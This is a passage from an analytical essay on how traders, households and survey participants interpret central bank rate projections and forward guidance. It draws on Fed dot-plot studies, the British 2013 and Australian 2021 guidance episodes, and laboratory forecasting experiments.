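A forecaster who changes their mind slowly will give too little weight to new dots and too much to old ones. Suppose traders expect a rate of 3% and the dots come out at 3.25%. The traders' forecast rises to 3.05% that day and to about 3.18% over the next two quarters, so the dots have most of their effect only by the time they are six months old. If bad inflation news has meanwhile raised the best forecast to 4%, slow traders might reach only 3.6%. An economist who looks at the day of the release will see traders underreact to the dots, while one who looks six months later will see a forecast between the old dots and the best forecast, as if traders were giving the old dots too much weight.

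The two studies also measure different things. The Chicago Fed's pass-through covers only the response to the part of the dots that traders did not expect. A trader who sets their own forecast at 3% because they expect the median dot to be 3% is relying heavily on the dots, but if the dot is then published at 3%, there is no surprise or response for the event study to measure. Engstrom's stronger result also comes from surveys, while the low pass-through is for market prices.

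In a footnote, the Chicago Fed's economists accept Engstrom's finding that markets absorb new information slowly, and add that markets are slow to absorb the dots too. Both sets of results could occur even if traders don't see the dots as a promise, since people are slow to revise old estimates of all kinds.

### Meetings with and without projections

The committee publishes projections at only half of its meetings. In *When the Fed Reveals Its Hand*, Martinez and Sinclair (2025) compared meetings with and without projections to see how much news the projections carry. They collected 18 measures of how far interest rates and other prices jump at the time of the committee's announcements. Between 2009 and 2024, the jumps were generally one and a half to two times as large at meetings with projections, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of the measures. In a newer draft,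 with data starting in 2013, they estimate that the jumps were two to three times as large.

Between 1994 and 2007, before the Federal Reserve published these projections, the jumps in March, June, September and December were no larger than in other months. This suggests that the gap does not exist simply because those months are busier. Press conferences cannot explain the gap either, because it has grown since 2019, when the chair began holding them at every meeting instead of only at those with projections.

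Martinez and Sinclair then compared the published projections with what Bloomberg's survey respondents had expected. Surprises in the growth, unemployment and inflation projections explained about 30% of the variation in the jumps at those meetings. Once they allowed for these surprises, the two kinds of meeting looked alike. The 30% is a rough figure because this step used only 19 meetings, but it was reasonably stable when they left out June 2022.

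Prices should move when a central bank tells traders something they didn't know, so bigger jumps don't mean that the projections confuse people. Martinez and Sinclair also model a less flattering explanation, in which traders hold on to the last projections between releases, so several weeks of news reaches prices at once when the next ones appear. Both explanations probably apply. Individual forecasters also revised their inflation forecasts after a surprise in the projections, as people do when they think a forecaster is well informed.

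### One announcement, two readings

A market price is an average, so it can hide opposite opinions about what an announcement means. In *Forward Guidance and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Andrade, Gaballo and colleagues (2019) looked for such differences in the American Survey of Professional Forecasters, which records each forecaster's answers separately. They studied the period from August 2011 to late 2012, when the committee gave a date until which it expected to keep rates low and then twice changed it to a later one.

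Forecasters' disagreement about interest rates one and two years ahead fell to its lowest level since the survey began collecting such forecasts in the early 1980s. Someone who looked only at these forecasts would have concluded that everyone had understood the message the same way.

Andrade and colleagues compared each forecaster's survey answers before and after each announcement and found that forecasters disagreed about the economy. Those they called optimists raised their forecasts of inflation and consumption by more than the average, while the pessimists raised both by less than the average or cut them. Both groups revised their interest-rate forecasts in much the same way.

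To find out why, Andrade and colleagues estimated the rule that forecasters had believed the Federal Reserve followed before the crisis. Suppose two forecasters both now expect a rate of 0.5% in two years. The optimist also expects higher inflation, which under the old rule would mean a rate of 1.5%. The optimist must therefore think the committee will keep rates lower than usual, as it would under an Odyssean promise. The pessimist expects a weak economy, for which the old rule gives 0.5% anyway, and so sees the guidance as only a gloomy Delphic forecast. On average, the optimists and pessimists in the survey differed in this way. The pattern was absent between early 2009 and mid-2011, when rates were already near zero but the committee had not yet named a date.

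The economists inferred from the forecasters' numbers, without asking them, which ones had read the statement as a promise. An optimist might have had some other reason to expect both strong growth and low rates. Still, this is the most direct evidence from this period that some experts can read a sentence as a promise while others read it as a forecast.

The split makes the announcement less effective, because in the economists' model the pessimists' spending cuts offset some of the optimists' extra spending. The central bank can make up for a small number of pessimists by promising low rates for longer. But if there are many, a longer period of low rates only convinces them that the slump will be worse, and the announcement does harm.

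### Guidance that made prices jumpier

If guidance settles people's expectations, bond yields should react less to economic news. Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues (2019), in *How to signal the future path of interest rates?*, checked this in seven rich countries, using periods up to November 2016 when policy rates were at or below 1%. They compared how strongly two-year government bond yields responded to news, and how much forecasters disagreed about interest rates one year ahead:

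| Type of guidance | Response of yields to news | Disagreement among forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended ("for an extended period") | About the same as with no guidance | About the same |
| Tied to economic conditions | Weaker | Roughly halved |
| Tied to a distant date | Almost none | Almost none |
| Tied to a near date | Much stronger | Slightly higher, if anything |

With distant dates, traders almost stopped reacting to new information, which is the closest result to what a believed promise would produce. The results for near dates are harder to explain. Ehrmann and colleagues use a model in which each trader has some private information. When the central bank speaks, traders rely less on their own information, so prices reflect less of it. A strong statement makes up for the loss, but a weak one may not, leaving everyone less certain than before. Warsh similarly worries about prices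 that merely reflect the dots.

In *Comment on “Can more public information raise uncertainty?”* (2019), Jeffrey Campbell, who helped introduce the terms Delphic and Odyssean, urged caution about the near-date result. Central banks don't choose their wording at random, and one may name a near date because rates are about to change, which is when traders would watch the news most closely anyway. Ehrmann and colleagues also found that guidance of every type reduced uncertainty when the central bank was buying bonds at the same time, perhaps because the purchases made its words more believable.

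Jain and Sutherland, in *How Do Central Bank Projections and Forward Guidance Influence Private-Sector Forecasts?*, compared 23 countries and found that publishing a projected policy rate reduced neither the spread of private forecasts nor their errors, but that forward guidance tended to reduce both, at least for interest rates. Accurate dots can't improve private forecasts much if forecasters discount them on the day they are published and then keep relying on them for too long.

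### Readers without money at stake

Traders lose money when they believe a wrong projection, and most other readers don't, so a pass-through of 0.2 among traders can't be used to estimate how a household, a journalist or a minister would respond to the same chart. Even among professionals, old dots seem to influence survey forecasters, who don't trade on their answers, more than they influence market prices. Two groups are too few to establish a pattern, but this difference is what one would expect if people update more carefully when mistakes cost them money.

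The evidence on how traders respond to rate projections comes almost entirely from years when the Fed chair submitted a dot and the committee's statement contained forward guidance. Both practices stopped in June 2026, so traders may respond differently now.

In these figures, taking the dots at face value predicted rates better than the market did. After a 25-basis-point surprise in the dots, rates ended up about 18 basis points higher on average. Someone who raised their forecast by the full 25 was off by seven, while the market, which moved by five, was off by 13. The range around the 18 is wide, so this may be luck. But it suggests that believing the dots on the day they come out is a fairly small mistake, and that continuing to believe them after the news has changed is a larger one.

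That mistake could be larger for estimates of AI progress. If a measure of AI ability doubles every four months, it grows by about 68% between quarterly releases, so a reader who quotes the old figure the day before a new release is quoting about 60% of the current level.

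## Episodes in which conditional guidance was taken as a promise

Traders as a group give little weight to the Federal Reserve's dots, but most people who hear about interest rates on the news have a mortgage or savings and don't trade. How they understood official guidance usually becomes clear only when a central bank changes course and somebody complains. The best-known complaints came in Britain in 2014 and Australia in 2022. Both central banks had attached conditions to their guidance, but people remembered only the year it mentioned.

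### Britain: a threshold that became a date

In August 2013, the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee announced that it intended not to raise interest rates from 0.5% "at least until" unemployment had fallen to "a threshold of 7%" (Bank of England, 2013). Unemployment was then 7.8%.

The guidance would be cancelled if the committee came to think that inflation would more likely than not be 2.5% or higher in 18 to 24 months' time, or if the public's inflation expectations drifted away from the 2% target. It would also be cancelled if the Bank's Financial Policy Committee decided that low rates threatened the financial system in a way that regulators could not contain by other means. Even if one of these "knockouts" occurred, the committee would not necessarily raise rates.

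The Bank of England's announcement gave no date, but a forecast published the same day did. In the *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013), the committee thought unemployment was as likely to reach 7% before the end of the forecast period, in the third quarter of 2016, as after it. The committee was unsure of this probability, so it drew it as a band five percentage points wide. The forecast also assumed that interest rates would stay at 0.5% throughout, which the committee did not present as the most likely path.

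City AM's *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016* was fair to call an earlier rise "unlikely". Unless a knockout applied, rates could rise before then only if unemployment reached 7% in time, which had about an even chance of happening, and the committee then chose to act. Later accounts dropped the uncertainty. By November, City AM's *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast* was treating the August forecast as a prediction that unemployment would stay above 7% until summer 2016. In June 2014, ten months after that forecast, David Ruffley, an MP, described the Bank's opening position as "no rate rises until 2016", according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014).

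Other readers were more sceptical. In November 2013 the Herald quoted the economist Jonathan Loynes as saying that markets never seemed to believe the August projections and had consistently expected a first rise in 2015. Households also expected rates to rise before late 2016, according to IHS's *Bank of England sounds upbeat note on economy, revises up growth forecasts*. Professional forecasters understood that 7% was a threshold, not a trigger. The Bank of England (2014) noted in its January minutes that forecasters in a Reuters survey had brought forward when they expected unemployment to reach 7%, to February 2015, but had not changed when they expected the first rate rise.

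Unemployment fell faster than even the forecasters had expected. It dropped below 7% in February 2014, about two and a half years before the date by which they had given it even odds of doing so, and the Bank of England (2014) confirmed in May that the August guidance had ceased to apply. The Bank had underestimated economic growth, but its bigger mistake was about productivity. It had expected output per worker to rise as demand recovered. Instead, productivity stayed weak and almost half a million more people found work within six months (Bank of England, *Inflation Report February 2014*, 2014).

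The committee's replacement guidance had no threshold. The committee judged that the economy had room to recover further before rates rose, and expected any rises to be gradual and to leave rates well below their pre-crisis average of 5%. Robert Peston of the BBC said the original guidance was in "the dustbin of monetary history", according to The Week's *Mark Carney's 'ingenious' reversal of forward guidance*.

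In June 2014 the governor, Mark Carney, said in a speech that the first rise in interest rates could come sooner than markets expected. Traders moved their bets on the first rise from early 2015 to the autumn of 2014. Less than two weeks later, Carney sounded much less hurried about raising rates when he appeared before the Treasury Committee. Pat McFadden, an MP on the committee, complained that the Bank was behaving like "an unreliable boyfriend", hot one day and cold the next. Chu (2014) reported the remark under the headline *Mark Carney behaving like 'unreliable boyfriend' over interest rate rises*, which applied it to Carney personally.

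McFadden also asked where people had got the idea of 2016. Carney said it came from the Bank's best estimate of unemployment, which had been "obviously wrong". McFadden said this meant there had been a date. "No, there was a forecast," Carney replied, and pointed to its very wide confidence band.

The Bank cut rates in August 2016 and did not raise them until November 2017, so anyone who had taken "no rise until 2016" as a promise would have got what they expected. McFadden complained about the changing signals along the way, and a central bank can provoke that complaint without breaking its word or even disappointing the people who misread its guidance.

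Carney told the MPs that he had no regrets. He said that he and his colleagues had visited 1,000 businesses, which had understood the guidance and had hired and invested because of it. He also said that surveys by the Bank's regional agents and by private firms supported this, though he was defending his own policy. In his annual *Report to the Treasury Select Committee* that September, Carney (2014) qualified the new guidance that rate rises would be gradual, warning that "this is an expectation, not a promise".

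The committee also worried that traders had become too sure of themselves. Before Carney's speech, market prices implied only a 15% chance of a rate rise in 2014. Charles Bean, then a deputy governor, told the MPs that his colleagues had been struck more by how certain traders seemed about the timing than by the date they expected. Rates did not rise in 2014, so the traders may have been right.

### Australia: a date backed by bond purchases

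In its February 2021 policy statement, the board of the Reserve Bank of Australia committed not to raise the cash rate, then 0.1%, until inflation was sustainably within its target range of 2% to 3%. It also forecast that this condition would not be met "until 2024 at the earliest".

The bank also backed its forecast by buying bonds. Since March 2020 it had been buying government bonds when necessary to hold the three-year yield at a target level. By 2021 the target was 0.1%, for a bond that matured in April 2024. That yield made sense only if the cash rate stayed at 0.1% until about then, and the bank would lose money on its bonds if it raised rates earlier. Readers therefore had a reason to take the date more seriously than an ordinary forecast.

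In public debate, people shortened the statement to "no rise until 2024". In late October 2021, new figures showed underlying inflation back inside the target range. Investors sold the April 2024 bond, and its yield rose to several times the target. The bank did not defend the target and formally dropped it on 2 November. It raised the cash rate in May 2022, when inflation was over 5%, and by November 2023 the rate was 4.35%. A rise of 4.25 percentage points adds about A$21,000 a year in interest to a variable-rate mortgage of A$500,000 if the lender passes it on in full.

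Borrowers complained that they had taken out large mortgages believing that rates would not rise before 2024. Philip Lowe, governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, told senators in November 2022 that he was sorry people had acted on what the bank had said and were now in a position they did not want to be in. He admitted that the bank had not made its caveats clear enough. In its own reviews that year, the bank acknowledged that its exit from the yield target had been disorderly and had damaged its reputation, and that people had paid more attention to the date than to the conditions. It decided to use guidance more sparingly.

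The complaints and the apology leave little doubt that some borrowers took the statement as a promise, but they don't show how many did. Someone struggling with a mortgage has a reason to remember the statement as firmer than it was. Strictly, the board kept its commitment, since inflation had more than reached the target range. But it got the date wrong by at least a year and a half, and the date was the part people could use when deciding how much to borrow.

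### The Federal Reserve's thresholds of 2012

According to the Minneapolis Fed's *The FOMC's forward guidance since the crisis*, the last date the Federal Reserve gave for keeping rates near zero was mid-2015. In December 2012 it replaced the date with thresholds of 6.5% for unemployment and 2.5% for projected inflation. Ben Bernanke, then chair, repeatedly described these as thresholds, not triggers.

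Unemployment fell faster than the committee had expected here too. By December 2013 it was close to the 6.5% threshold, and the committee said it would probably hold rates near zero until well after unemployment fell below that level. It dropped the threshold in March 2014, and unemployment fell below 6.5% the next month. The committee first raised rates in December 2015, when unemployment was 5%.

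Anyone who had mistaken the threshold for a trigger was therefore wrong by about 20 months, but borrowers had no reason to complain, because loans stayed cheap for longer than they expected. They had no reason to complain about the earlier dates either. All of them passed without a rise, which was consistent with the guidance because "at least through" sets only a minimum. Some people may well have read "at least through late 2014" as a firm promise, but the committee kept rates low past that date, so their misreading was never exposed.

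### The 2020 guidance and the late response to inflation

In September 2020 the committee said it expected to keep rates near zero until the labour market had reached maximum employment, and until inflation had risen to 2% and was on track to exceed it moderately for some time. In December it added that it would keep buying at least $120 billion of bonds a month until it had made "substantial further progress" towards its goals. By December 2021 unemployment was 3.9% and inflation 6.1%, but rates were still near zero and the committee's statement still contained much of the guidance, as the investment research firm TrendMacro points out. The committee did not raise rates until March 2022.

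This guidance may have misled the officials who wrote it more than anyone else. Donald Kohn and Gauti Eggertsson blame it for part of the delay in raising rates, and there is a plausible mechanism. A central bank normally acts on a forecast, but the 2020 guidance made the committee wait until the economy had reached maximum employment. Officials also wanted to stop buying bonds before they raised rates, so they first had to slow the purchases, which they did not begin to do until November 2021.

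On the other side, most officials thought for much of 2021 that the inflation would pass, and they would probably have waited without any guidance. A rough calculation helps to separate the two explanations. In December 2021 the median official expected inflation of 2.6% and unemployment of 3.5% at the end of 2022. Take the rule that Money and Banking estimated from the committee's projections, with normal unemployment at 4% and the inflation-adjusted normal rate at 0.5%, which were the medians at the time. It gives

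$$i = 0.5 + 2.6 + 1.25\,(2.6 - 2) - 0.5\,(3.5 - 4) = 4.1$$

The median dot for the end of 2022 was 0.9%. Even if officials had been right that inflation would fall to 2.6%, the rule describing their usual behaviour gave a rate about three points higher. A bad inflation forecast can't account for that gap. The guidance might, but so might the committee's habit of moving in small steps, which the rule leaves out. The calculation makes it more believable that the committee treated its guidance as binding, but it doesn't show how long any resulting delay in raising rates lasted.

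In August 2025, the committee revised its long-run strategy and gave up the idea of deliberately letting inflation run above 2% to make up for earlier shortfalls. The following June, it dropped forward guidance from its statement.

### Central banks that publish their own rate path

New Zealand's central bank has published a projected path for interest rates since 1997, Norway's since 2005 and Sweden's since 2007. Each bank revises its path several times a year. The table compares the first rate rise readers could expect from each projection with the first rise that followed. It also includes Britain and Australia.

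| Central bank | Guidance or projection | Expected first rise | Actual first rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | August 2013 | Second half of 2016, as the press read it | November 2017 |
| Australia | February 2021 | 2024 at the earliest | May 2022 |
| Norway | December 2020 | First half of 2022 | September 2021 |
| New Zealand | May 2021 | Second half of 2022 | October 2021 |
| Sweden | February 2022 | Second half of 2024 | April 2022 |

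These years were unusually hard to forecast, so the table makes rate paths look less accurate than they normally are. But central banks that publish a rate path can miss by as much as those that don't. Sweden's central bank forecast no rise for more than two years, then raised its rate eleven weeks later.

Norway's central bank handled its missed forecast best. In March 2021 it moved the expected first rate rise to the second half of that year, in June it indicated September, and in September it raised rates. A Norwegian borrower who followed the news heard the forecast change twice before paying any more. In October 2021 the Australian board was still giving 2024 for its first rise, and Australian borrowers had about six months between the collapse of the yield target and the actual rise.

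Traders don't treat the paths as promises. In early 2022 they were betting on a Swedish rate rise long before 2024. Jain and Sutherland's comparison found no clear effect on private forecasts, which also suggests that professionals keep their own opinions. How households in these countries understand the paths is much less clear. Swedish borrowers with variable-rate mortgages had as much reason to feel misled in April 2022 as Australian ones did a week later.

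The Bank of England had long resisted publishing its own rate path for fear that people would see it as a promise. When Bernanke reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024, he dismissed this concern and pointed to central banks that had published paths successfully, MNI reported. He thought that if the Bank did publish a path, it should be a single one agreed by the committee, as in Sweden, rather than a dot plot, but he made no formal recommendation.

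Bean, by then retired from the Bank, had taken the opposite view a few weeks earlier. He told MNI that a rate path "ends up being treated as a promise" when it is only a central expectation that will almost certainly turn out wrong. In his view, publishing a path would make the Bank look more certain than it was, and the Bank would then lose credibility when rates departed from the path. He thought academics liked rate paths more than policymakers did because academics knew less about the practical problems.

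Bean had lived through the 2013 episode, in which people took an unemployment forecast as a promise. That is some evidence for his fear, but it also weakens his case against publishing a rate path, because the Bank had not published one and people inferred one anyway from the closest number available. The experience of Norway, New Zealand and Sweden supports Bernanke's view about traders, but the question is still open for the general public.

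### Do officials bind themselves?

Kevin Warsh, the current Federal Reserve chair, has said that policymakers who reveal their forecasts "can become prisoners of their own words", according to MNI's *Regional Fed Banks Could Face Revamp Under Warsh*. *Why the Fed’s Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless—Or Worse* (Steil and Schuster, 2026) says that officials who forecast a rate decision have an incentive to vote for it later, even when newer data have discredited the forecast.

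In November 2026, 金融界 reported that Jon Hilsenrath, a visiting scholar at Duke University, had counted 39 important turns in Federal Reserve policy since the Fed began publishing quarterly projections in 2007. These include the starts and ends of rate cycles and changes in bond purchases. About two-thirds came in the last few months of the year, compared with 32% in the previous two decades. He blames the practice of making forecasts for the end of the calendar year. By September that date is close, so investors are more likely to read the forecast as a commitment, and officials are more likely to pack their changes into the remaining months. In September 2025, for example, the median official expected cuts of three-quarters of a point by December. A government shutdown then delayed much of the economic data, but the committee made the full cuts anyway.

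The clustering looks real. If "the last few months" means September to December, they contain three of the eight regular meetings, so an even spread would put about a third of the turns there. If each of the 39 turns had a 32% chance of coming late, two-thirds of them (26) or more would do so less than once in ten thousand tries. The turns are not independent, since one bond-buying programme leads to the next, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Counting only the starts and ends of runs of rate changes from 2007 to 2025 gives a similar share, nine out of fourteen.

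The projections may not have caused policy to turn late in the year. Officials first published rate projections in January 2012, and turns were already coming late in the year before then. Of the four big steps that the Minneapolis Fed lists before that date, three came between September and December: near-zero rates in December 2008 and new bond-buying programmes in November 2010 and September 2011. The 2008 financial crisis peaked in the autumn for reasons unrelated to anyone's forecast.

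The calendar could also account for some of the later turns. Until 2019 the chair held a press conference only at the quarterly meetings with projections, two of which come in September and December. If officials saved their big decisions for meetings where they could explain them, half the turns would come in those two months even if nobody felt bound. With a 50% chance for each turn, 26 or more out of 39 would come late about 3% of the time, which leaves much less to explain, though still something.

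A more direct test is whether officials do what they have projected. MNI notes that they projected four rate rises for 2016 and made one, so their projections did not bind them. The median dot from March matched the year-end rate in only one of the nine years from 2015 to 2025, excluding 2020 and 2021, when rates stayed near zero. The median dot from September matched it in seven.

This is what Hilsenrath's argument predicts, but so does ordinary forecasting, because three months is a short time and officials know their own plans. Cases in which the outlook changed after September are better evidence. In late 2018 share prices fell sharply, but the committee still made the rise it had projected for December, which is consistent with officials feeling bound by their projections. It reversed course the following year, a change that Romer and Romer (2026) treat as a distinct policy episode.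 However, in October 2019 the committee made a cut that the September median had not included, and in late 2023 it skipped a rise that the median had included. These two clear departures in nine years suggest that officials feel bound by their projections only weakly, if at all, and for a few months at most.

Traders have fully priced in a quarter-point rise in December 2026, in line with most officials' September dots. If the rise comes, it will fit both explanations.

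Written guidance seems to bind officials more than dots do. The whole committee has to decide to drop a condition from its statement, and everyone notices when it does, whereas an official can move a dot alone and anonymously. This may be why the 2020 guidance lasted as long as it did while officials changed their dots every quarter.

### What makes people see a promise

The evidence is strongest against guidance that names a date. The British and Australian disputes were both over a particular year, although the Bank of England had deliberately avoided naming one. Ehrmann and colleagues found that even professional traders almost stopped responding to economic news when a central bank named a distant date. Households can plan a mortgage around a year such as 2024 far more easily than around a condition such as inflation being "sustainably within the target range".

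Single numbers have a more mixed record. The 7% threshold caused little confusion among forecasters, who understood that reaching it would not automatically trigger a rate rise. The trouble came from using one date to represent a range of possible dates. The Bank published the range and the odds, but journalists and politicians left them out as they repeated the story.

There are good theoretical reasons why backing a forecast with action makes it more believable, and Australia's yield target is the clearest example. The target also made the forecast fail publicly, within days, when the bank stopped buying bonds. But the bank had also put a date in its policy statement and left it unchanged for most of a year, so this one case can't show how much each of these features contributed.

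Norway's experience suggests that frequent revision probably helps, but Britain's is less clear. The Bank of England revised its unemployment forecast every quarter, and McFadden still complained that its signals kept changing. The difference may be timing. Norway's central bank changed its path in scheduled reports, whereas Carney shifted expectations in an after-dinner speech. People who see a forecast change on schedule can learn to expect revisions, but they are more likely to read a change between reports as the bank changing its mind.

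Complaints are also a biased sample, because people complain when a mistaken belief costs them money. The record therefore contains many borrowers who faced higher rates than they expected and hardly any who faced lower ones. To find out how many people take a forecast as a promise, researchers have to ask them before anyone knows the outcome.

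## Experiments on how people read forecasts, ranges and scenarios

In an experiment, researchers choose who sees which forecast and record everyone's response, including the responses of people who would never complain. Readers who see a range around a forecast tend to rely slightly less on the central number, but they also depart less from the forecast after a large error. It is harder to say whether they take the forecast as a promise, because the researchers mostly measured how closely people followed a forecast and did not ask what they thought the forecaster owed them.

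### Forecasting for pay in a simulated economy

In a laboratory economy, participants work in groups, usually of seven, and earn money for accurate forecasts over 30 or more rounds. Software simulates the households, the firms and the central bank. The simulated households and firms act on the group's median forecast, so the participants' forecasts partly determine the inflation they are trying to predict.

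Rholes and Petersen (2021), in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, used this equation for inflation in each round:

$$\pi_t = 1.54\,E(\pi_{t+1}) - 0.58\,E(\pi_{t+2}) + 0.08\,r_t$$

Here $E(\pi_{t+1})$ and $E(\pi_{t+2})$ are the group's median forecasts for the next two rounds, and $r_t$ is a random disturbance to demand, 57% of which carries over into the next round. Participants knew how the economy worked and could see the current disturbance.

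In such a group there are two reasons to copy a published projection. The central bank may forecast well, and if the others copy its projection, they will help to make it come true. To separate these reasons, Rholes and Petersen had some people forecast alone, each in a private economy. When the bank published a single number, 41% of forecasts made in groups and 36% of those made alone came within five basis points of it. Without any projection, 15% of forecasts made in groups and 11% of those made alone came that close by chance. Subtracting these leaves 26 and 25 percentage points, so people seem to have used the number mainly because it saved them work. When the bank added a band, however, people on their own used the projection much less than people in groups.

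In experiments such as *Building central bank credibility*, people forecast alone and their forecasts don't affect inflation. This is closer to the situation of someone reading an estimate of AI progress, who can't make the estimate come true by agreeing with it, at least not within minutes.

### Which projections people copy

Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen (2020), in *Coordinating expectations through central bank projections*, tested what a central bank should publish. They had 168 students in 24 groups forecast inflation and the output gap, which is how far output is above or below its normal level. Six groups saw no projection, and six saw a projected path for interest rates. The other twelve saw projections of inflation and output. For six of these groups, the bank assumed that everyone would forecast rationally. For the other six, it assumed that people would rely partly on past figures,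 as participants in earlier experiments had done. Every projection had a band around it, and the experimenters stressed that the projections were not promises.

| What the bank published | Inflation forecasts within 5 basis points of the bank's | Variability of inflation in the second run (1 = everyone rational) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11% | 1.50 |
| Interest-rate path | 13% | 1.14 |
| Inflation and output, assuming rational forecasts | 38% | 1.04 |
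| Inflation and output, assuming backward-looking forecasts | Over 40% | 2.37 |

The 11% in the top row are forecasts that matched the rational projection by chance. The interest-rate path did little better, because participants had to work out what it implied for inflation. In the first run, the path also increased disagreement about inflation by 85%. The rational projections of inflation and output reduced disagreement about output, but only in the second run, when participants had some experience. None of the projections made participants' forecasts significantly more accurate.

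The backward-looking projection was meant to reflect how people think. Many participants copied it, and others, expecting this, forecast even larger swings in inflation. Inflation became more than twice as variable as it would have been with rational forecasters. A publisher who adjusts a forecast to fit the public's habits can reinforce those habits.

After the bank made a large error, participants became less likely to use the interest-rate path or the backward-looking inflation projection. Errors in the rational projections had no significant effect on their use. Perhaps participants could tell that the rational projections missed mostly because of unforeseeable disturbances, whereas the backward-looking ones also had avoidable errors. But the rational inflation projections missed by only 24 basis points on average, against 56 for the backward-looking ones, and this smaller error could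 also explain the difference. Since every projection came with a band, the experiment can't show whether the band helped.

### A promise that the bank always kept

Kryvtsov and Petersen (2019), in *Central Bank Communication That Works*, came closer to comparing a forecast with a promise. They had 224 undergraduates forecast prices, spending and interest rates for 70 rounds. The simulated central bank adjusted its interest rate in only 56% of rounds, chosen at random. A quarter of the groups received no announcements, and each of the others received one of these:

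- **Backward-looking:** "The interest rate increased last period", or decreased. Participants could already see this on their screens.
- **Forecast:** "The interest rate will likely increase this period", or decrease. Because the bank left its rate alone in 44% of rounds, whatever it had announced, at least that share of these forecasts should have failed.
- **Commitment:** "The interest rate will remain unchanged for 3 periods", or some other number. The bank always kept its word.

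As the rounds went by, participants relied more on the commitment and less on the forecast. They seem to have learned which announcements they could count on. But even the commitment did not significantly improve their interest-rate forecasts, although anyone who believed it only had to enter the current rate. After long spells without a change, participants relied on it less. Kryvtsov and Petersen offer two explanations but can't tell which is right: some participants didn't understand the commitment, or they didn't believe it even though the bank never broke it.

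The backward-looking announcement steadied people's forecasts most, although it contained no new information. After demand rose unexpectedly by one percentage point, participants with no announcements raised their price forecasts by a total of 104 basis points over two rounds. Fully informed, rational forecasters would have raised theirs by less, although prices in the experiment then rose even more than participants expected. The backward-looking announcement reduced the rise in participants' forecasts by about a third, and the other two announcements reduced it by about a sixth.

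Nearly all of the benefit went to the less accurate forecasters. Without announcements, they raised their price forecasts by 130 basis points, compared with 80 for the more accurate forecasters. With the backward-looking announcement, they raised them by 66 and the more accurate forecasters by 77, so the two groups disagreed much less. The less accurate forecasters had probably not been paying attention to interest rates until the announcement reminded them. If most of a publisher's readers are not specialists, a plain sentence about what has just happened may help them more than another projection.

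### One number or a band

In the group part of Rholes and Petersen's experiment, 126 people saw no inflation projection, a projection as a line of single numbers, or the same line with green shading around it. The experimenters explained that inflation would land in the shading about 66% of the time.

The single numbers were more persuasive than the band. Among participants new to the task, 86% of those who saw single numbers forecast the next round's inflation much as a rational forecaster would, compared with 57% of those who saw the band. The single numbers also reduced disagreement, but with the band, disagreement was not reliably lower than with no projection. Rholes and Petersen did not test what happened after a particularly bad forecast.

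They also asked participants how far off they expected to be. People who saw no projection said about 30 basis points, people who saw single numbers said 20, and people who saw the band said 33. Rholes and Petersen consider all of these far too confident, because they think a realistic answer was 113. But 113 basis points is the typical size of a new disturbance to demand, and a disturbance moves inflation by much less. If everyone forecasts rationally, inflation is some multiple $a$ of the disturbance, and the equation for inflation gives

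$$a = 1.54(0.57a) - 0.58(0.57^2 a) + 0.08 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \approx 0.26$$

A typical new disturbance therefore moves inflation by about 29 basis points. Actual participants probably made inflation somewhat more variable than that, so a realistic answer would have been a little higher. On this calculation, participants who saw a band or nothing were about right, and only those who saw a single number were clearly overconfident.

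The band still had a cost, because participants should have copied its centre however wide it was. The formula for the best pass-through shows why. If the bank's forecast is the best anyone can make, a participant's error is the bank's unavoidable error, with variance $s_1^2$, plus a mistake of the participant's own, with variance $m^2$. The participant's error variance $s_0^2$ is then $s_1^2 + m^2$, and the covariance $k$ of the two errors is $s_1^2$, so

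$$w = \frac{s_0^2 - k}{s_0^2 + s_1^2 - 2k} = \frac{m^2}{m^2} = 1$$

The bank's own error variance cancels out, so uncertainty about the future is no reason to move away from the best available forecast. In the experiment, this held as long as the rest of the group also forecast sensibly. Participants who moved away from the centre after seeing the band seem to have taken the difficulty of the task as a sign that the bank was bad at forecasting.

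That inference may be fair outside the laboratory. A group that estimates that AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.1 to 3 may be telling readers that the evidence is poor, and a reader with better evidence should then choose an estimate away from the centre of the range.

### What a band is worth after a miss

A publisher may accept less influence at first if giving a range limits the damage when the forecast fails. In a talk, McMahon (2025) called this a trade-off between influence today and influence tomorrow. *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026) tested this trade-off on a representative sample of the British public. Participants did the experiment twice, with a different simulated economy each time, for about 1,600 runs in total.

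In each run, a participant studied twelve years of inflation data and forecast the next three years. The participant then saw the central bank's forecast, either as single numbers or as a fan chart, and could revise their own. The experimenters then revealed the first year's inflation, which differed from the bank's forecast by a random amount. The participant revised again, saw an updated forecast from the bank and revised one last time.

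At the start, 65% of participants' forecasts for the final year were within half a percentage point of the bank's. The share rose to 90% once people saw the bank's forecast, and fell back to 65% after the miss. It rose again when the bank updated its forecast, but only to 84%.

Before inflation missed the bank's forecast, people who saw a fan chart were about 3 basis points further from that forecast than people who saw single numbers. The fan chart helped most after the worst misses, when inflation came in far too high and moved away from where the bank expected it to end up. People who had seen a fan chart were then 25 basis points closer to the bank's forecast than people who had seen single numbers. McMahon and colleagues call this insurance, and argue that the benefit far outweighs the slightly larger gap before the miss.

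Their own estimates make the bargain look less good than that. After other kinds of miss, people who had seen a fan were about 3 basis points further away, as they had been before it. Let $p$ be the share of misses that are of the worst kind. Counting the distances before and after the miss equally, the net cost of the fan in basis points is

$$3.1 + 2.9\,(1-p) - 25.3\,p = 6.0 - 28.2\,p$$

The fan's benefits outweigh its drawbacks only if $p$ is above about 21%, or one miss in five. Averaged over all the misses in the experiment, the fan's benefit after the miss was about one basis point, too small to distinguish from zero. There was no clear difference after the bank updated its forecast either, so seeing a fan did not bring the average reader measurably closer to the bank's forecast. A publisher might still want a fan as protection against a disastrous miss, which may do more harm than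 many small ones.

The bank's forecasts in the experiment were also the best possible by design, so participants were always right to keep relying on them. In real life, a large miss may mean that the forecaster's model is wrong, so it is reasonable for readers to trust it somewhat less. If a fan chart keeps them relying on a bad model, only the publisher benefits.

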